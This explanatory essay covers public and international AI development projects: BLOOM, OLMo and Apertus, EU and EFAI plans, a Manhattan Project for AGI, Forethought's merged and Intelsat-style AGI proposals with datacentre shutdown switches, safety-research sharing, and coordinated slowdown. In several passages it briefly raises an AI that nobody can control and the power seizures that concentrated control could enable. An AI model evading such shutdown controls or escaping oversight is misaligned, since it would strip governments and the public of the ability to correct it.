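| BLOOM (2022) | BigScience, an international collaboration | 176 billion | 366 billion | 3.9 × 10²³ |
| OLMo 2 32B (2025) | Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit | 32 billion | 6 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁴ |
| Apertus 70B (2025) | Two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |

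The company Hugging Face started BigScience in 2021, and more than 1,000 researchers took part. They trained a language model, BLOOM, on 46 human languages and 13 programming languages, using 384 chips on a French public supercomputer for about three and a half months. Training BLOOM took slightly more compute than training GPT-3 had two years earlier. In English, BLOOM did about as well as older models of its size but worse than newer ones.

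Bad timing was one reason BLOOM was weaker than it could have been. BigScience began the training run on 11 March 2022, and DeepMind published its Chinchilla results on 29 March. DeepMind's formula predicts a loss of 1.99 for BLOOM and about 1.96 for a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 920 billion tokens, which would have taken the same compute to train and been much cheaper to run. If DeepMind had shared its findings a few months earlier, BigScience could have built a better model with the same machines.

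The Allen Institute releases its training data and code, along with copies of its models from many points during training. Researchers can use these to study when a model acquires an ability, or to search the training data for the source of an answer, which they can't do with Claude or GPT. In March 2025 the institute reported that OLMo 2 32B outperformed two of OpenAI's smaller and older models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini, on a set of academic tests. That August the National Science Foundation and Nvidia committed $152 million to a project led by the institute to build open models for science.

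Training Apertus took about six million chip-hours on a Swiss public supercomputer, and its training data covers more than 1,000 languages. Its developers found that it performed about as well as a Llama 3.1 model of the same size on general language tests, but Meta had released that model 14 months earlier. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, so Apertus used a third of GPT-4's compute two and a half years later. The four-month lag between closed and open models applies to models from companies that release their weights. Models whose training data and methods are also public are much further behind.

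Europe's next attempt is larger. In June 2026 the European Commission chose a consortium called EUROPA, led by the Italian company Domyn, to build an open model with more than 400 billion parameters, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan for multilingual AI dominance through open-source innovation*. The model must work in all 24 official EU languages. The consortium will get up to 2.5 per cent of EuroHPC's capacity for a year.

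The newsletter aicentral points out in *Sovereign Compute* that there was only one winner, so the plan has no fallback if EUROPA fails. The reason to concentrate the compute is that one large run will probably produce a better model than several small ones. But a large number of parameters guarantees little. BLOOM had more than twice as many parameters as Apertus but was trained with a sixteenth as much compute.

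### A CERN for AI

In February 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, announced €200 billion of investment in AI, including huge data centres called gigafactories. "We want to replicate the success of CERN in Geneva," she said. Swissinfo asked what this meant for Switzerland, and a spokeswoman replied that the reference to CERN was symbolic (*Switzerland risks exclusion from Europe's 'CERN for AI'*).

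Others have used the phrase "CERN for AI" for quite different institutions. euRobotics, a European robotics association, proposed a central hub with shared computing and testing facilities for a network of research centres. Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, notes that a CERN for AI could replace or complement companies' AI development, and could sell its inventions in various ways. He is unsure whether to keep using the term because these choices matter so much.

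The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, has one of the more detailed plans. It proposes a public institution to develop trustworthy general-purpose AI, with €30 billion to €35 billion over its first three years, mostly for compute. The institution would pursue several lines of research at once and model its organisation on ARPA.

The case for it has three premises: frontier research costs more than any university can pay, companies left to themselves will not make AI trustworthy enough, and Europe, having missed earlier technology booms, needs its own AI companies, which a strong public laboratory would help create.

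The premise about cost is clearly true, but it may undermine the plan, because €10 billion to €12 billion a year is only slightly more than Anthropic spent on compute in the third quarter of 2026 alone. The premise about trustworthiness is plausible, but it leaves open what to build. CERN's physicists agreed on which particle to look for and what machine could find it, whereas AI researchers have no agreed test of whether a model is trustworthy. Backing several lines of research is reasonable given that uncertainty, though it divides the compute.

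The economic premise is the weakest. A European AI laboratory could do good research without making the industry competitive, as happened with Britain's Alvey programme.

Seven European countries took a step towards such a laboratory on 2 December 2026, when they launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI). It will do research that is too expensive for a university team and too far from a product for many investors, including work on world models. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* reports that private partners, among them AMD, have promised €800 million over five years in money, computing and engineering help. The laboratory will be a non-profit owned by a consortium of states, but it will choose its own projects.

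The countries are considering contributing 100 million chip-hours a year. That is equivalent to about 11,400 chips running constantly, enough to train Apertus roughly 16 times. OpenAI has the equivalent of 1.7 million H100 chips, so EFAI would have less than 1 per cent of OpenAI's computing power if its chips were about as good as H100s. The founders have not announced where the hours will come from. If the chips are scattered across many sites, the laboratory may struggle to run its largest experiments. It promises open science but also hopes to found companies, and it has not yet set the terms for releasing its models.

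CERN itself plans to use AI for particle physics, which suits it better. In October it agreed with the French company Mistral to build a model trained on billions of simulated particle collisions, according to CNA's *CERN and Mistral partner to build Flare*. Physicists can check such a model against decades of data from their own experiments.

### A Manhattan Project for general intelligence

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. Congress would let the government sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The Defense Department would also give the project its highest priority rating, so suppliers would fill the project's orders before other customers' orders for the same goods.

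The recommendation makes sense if more money and equipment would soon produce AGI, if the first country to build it would gain a decisive advantage, and if a state programme would build it sooner than companies on their own.

Kristinn Thórisson, an AI researcher in Iceland, rejects the idea that money would produce AGI. In *Laughable Madness*, he argues that the Manhattan Project had a well-tested theory of the nucleus, while nobody has a proper theory of intelligence. He compares the plan for AGI to a Manhattan Project for alchemy in the 1100s, when people tried to make gold without knowing what matter was. He expects the plan to produce some new technology, but nothing that was intended, and to draw other countries into an arms race.

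Thórisson's point about theory is still sound, because scaling laws predict a model's loss without explaining what intelligence requires. But engineers have often made machines work before anyone could explain them fully, as with the steam engine. He also expected a disappointing continuation of existing AI, and wrote that such systems go straight from input to output without anything like thought. That was already a poor description of OpenAI's o1, and similar models have since solved difficult mathematics problems. His argument is a good reason to doubt any date for AGI, but a weaker reason to think more spending will achieve little.

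The belief that a rival is racing can also be wrong. American scientists built the atomic bomb partly because they feared that Germany would have one first. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022), Hitler decided against a crash programme in June 1942, after his advisers estimated that it would take three to four years. The American project therefore made nuclear weapons arrive sooner without stopping a German bomb. China has capable AI companies that are real competitors, but their existence doesn't show that its government is attempting a crash programme for AGI. Congress would need evidence of such a programme before starting one in response.

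Being first may also be worth less than it was with the bomb. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that a country either has a nuclear weapon or does not, and that even an old, crude one changes its position in the world. The value of AI rises by degrees, and companies want to sell it widely. A country six months behind might then lose some trade and military advantage without losing everything. This argument fails if AI can quickly improve itself, because a short lead could then become a very long one. The dispute over whether to race is therefore largely the dispute between Yudkowsky and Hanson about sudden leaps.

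In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) argues that comparisons with nuclear weapons are misdirecting AI policy. She partly accepts the comparison between an American president, who can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company, who can decide to release a model that might eventually harm millions of people. She thinks it usefully draws attention to the danger of giving one person so much responsibility. But a launch kills directly, whereas a released model does harm later, when many people misuse it. Gibbons wants the government to have more time to deal with these threats, and a programme meant to win a race would give it less.

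It is also unclear what the state would add. Private companies already invest a larger share of the economy in AI than the Manhattan Project used, though only part of that money goes to research. The government could help with permits, electricity and protection against spies without running the project.

### One Western project, or an international one

A government could also merge the Western labs' efforts to build AGI. Forethought, an organisation that researches how to handle the arrival of very advanced AI, examines this option in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). The analysis focuses on racing, the security of model weights and the concentration of power.

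A single project would end the race between OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other Western labs, though teams inside it might still compete. Competition between companies also has some benefits, because they examine each other's models and publish safety research to look responsible. The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. If the labs pooled their chips, they might lengthen their lead and have more time to pause for safety work. But China could respond by merging its own labs, and a large bureaucracy could slow the Western project.

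Merging projects could also either reduce or increase the risk of theft. Suppose three projects each have an independent 10 per cent chance of having their weights stolen in a given year. The chance that at least one does is about 27 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for a single project with the same defences. But a single project would be a more valuable target. If spies tried hard enough to raise its risk above 27 per cent, the merger would have made theft more likely.

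Forethought worries most that a single project would concentrate power. The project would have no Western competitor able to expose its abuses, and less reason to sell its best models to everyone else. Its close work with the government would also make it easier for a small group to seize control. Its designers could add checks, such as letting many companies sell access to its models, but such rules would be easier to repeal than competition would be to abolish. Forethought is very uncertain, but its best guess is that merging the labs would do more harm than good.

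Supporters of a merger could reply that every extra project is another chance for somebody to build an AI that nobody can control. If that risk is high and good regulation is unlikely, fewer projects might be safer despite the concentration of power. The two sides disagree about whether a badly controlled AI is more dangerous than a badly controlled government, and neither side can measure these risks.

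A later note, Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), proposes sharing the project among countries to limit the concentration of power. Its model is Intelsat, the international organisation that set up a global system of communications satellites in the 1960s. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) argued that Intelsat is a better precedent than CERN or the Manhattan Project, because people will probably use AGI mainly for commerce.

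The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would ban frontier training outside the project and pay one or more companies to do the work. Training runs would be perhaps three to ten times larger than otherwise. The United States would have 52 per cent of the votes, enough to win ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions, such as releasing model weights, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of six founders. The other eight founders would have 15 per cent between them, so all nine voting together would have 67 per cent, just over the two-thirds threshold.

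Half of the data centres would be outside the United States, and all of them would have switches that let the leaders of any founding country shut them down. Each founding country would also hold part of the encrypted weights. The monopoly is meant to let the project pause for a few months when its systems become dangerous. The plan would probably bring AGI sooner, which Forethought accepts in return for more control over its development.

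All of this depends on the United States letting other countries veto its decisions about a technology its companies lead. The other founders have some influence, since the Dutch company ASML makes machines that every advanced chip factory needs. Forethought thinks the idea would become realistic only if governments came to believe that AGI was close. Its argument for working out the details now, in case that happens, is more convincing than its argument that the project would work.

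### Sharing safety research between rivals

Rival labs could pool their safety research without merging. Suppose four labs each have a 5 per cent chance of a serious accident each year, and one finds a method that halves the risk. If it keeps the method to itself, the chance of at least one accident falls from 18.5 to 16.4 per cent. If all four labs use it, the chance falls to 9.6 per cent. A serious accident anywhere could bring lawsuits and strict laws for the whole industry, so the lab that found the method would also benefit from sharing it.

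The obstacle is that much safety research also makes models more capable. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train AI from human feedback. People compare pairs of results, a second model learns to predict which they will prefer, and the main model learns to produce results that the second model rates highly. The researchers wanted AI to do what people intend. The same method later made ChatGPT pleasant and useful enough to attract millions of users.

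Research on supervising models at tasks too hard for people to check has the same double use. A lab that can tell good answers from bad ones can reward the good ones in training and so build a better model. Its managers may then treat the method as a commercial secret, even if its inventors consider it safety work. Withholding the method could also be right if sharing it would speed up the race between AI developers.

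Labs can share other safety information more easily. A company that learns how criminals tricked a rival's model can protect its own without learning how the rival trained that model. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI belong to the Frontier Model Forum, whose members agreed in 2025 to exchange information about threats, weaknesses in their models and dangerous capabilities. That summer OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models and published what they found.

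Safety methods that also improve capabilities need a different arrangement. A trusted organisation could read the labs' unpublished work and decide which parts to pass on, but its staff would know every lab's secrets. Public funding avoids this problem because researchers with no product to protect can publish from the start. In February 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft pledged money to the Alignment Project, the UK AI Security Institute's programme to support research on keeping AI under human control.

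### Slowing down together

Labs could also coordinate to slow down, so that none of them has to fear being the only one to stop. An open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", took up the idea in July 2026. Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* followed on 12 September and set out three steps: outside evaluators inside the labs, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries.

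Anthropic committed to the evaluators on its own, but it can't coordinate on pace without its rivals. Sam Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, posted "Dario is right", according to the news agency ANI. But Altman's only specific promise was to match Anthropic on evaluators. Three days later Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry did not need to slow down together, and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns, ETV Bharat reported. Companies also have a legal reason for caution, since American competition law can punish rivals who agree to limit what they produce.

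The American government was unwilling to slow AI down. By 14 September Trump had said that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, according to Axios. Later that month he said that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", CBS News reported. On 29 September he and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, outside auditors and board committees, which might make a company more careful but don't limit how fast it develops AI.

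Cooperation between countries went a little further. After Trump met China's president, Xi Jinping, the United States announced on 25 September that the two countries would set up a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue. The channel could stop one government from mistaking an accident for an attack. It could also help officials build the trust they would need for a later agreement on the pace of AI development, though neither government has proposed one.

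Anyone drafting such an agreement would have to decide what to limit. A cap on the size of training runs is the easiest to write, but it might not stop progress, since GPT-5 was better than GPT-4.5 and probably took less compute to train. A cap on a lab's total research compute would be harder to evade, but inspectors would need access to the company's records to see how many of its chips were used for research. Chinese companies would have to accept the same limit, or American labs could lose their lead during a long pause.
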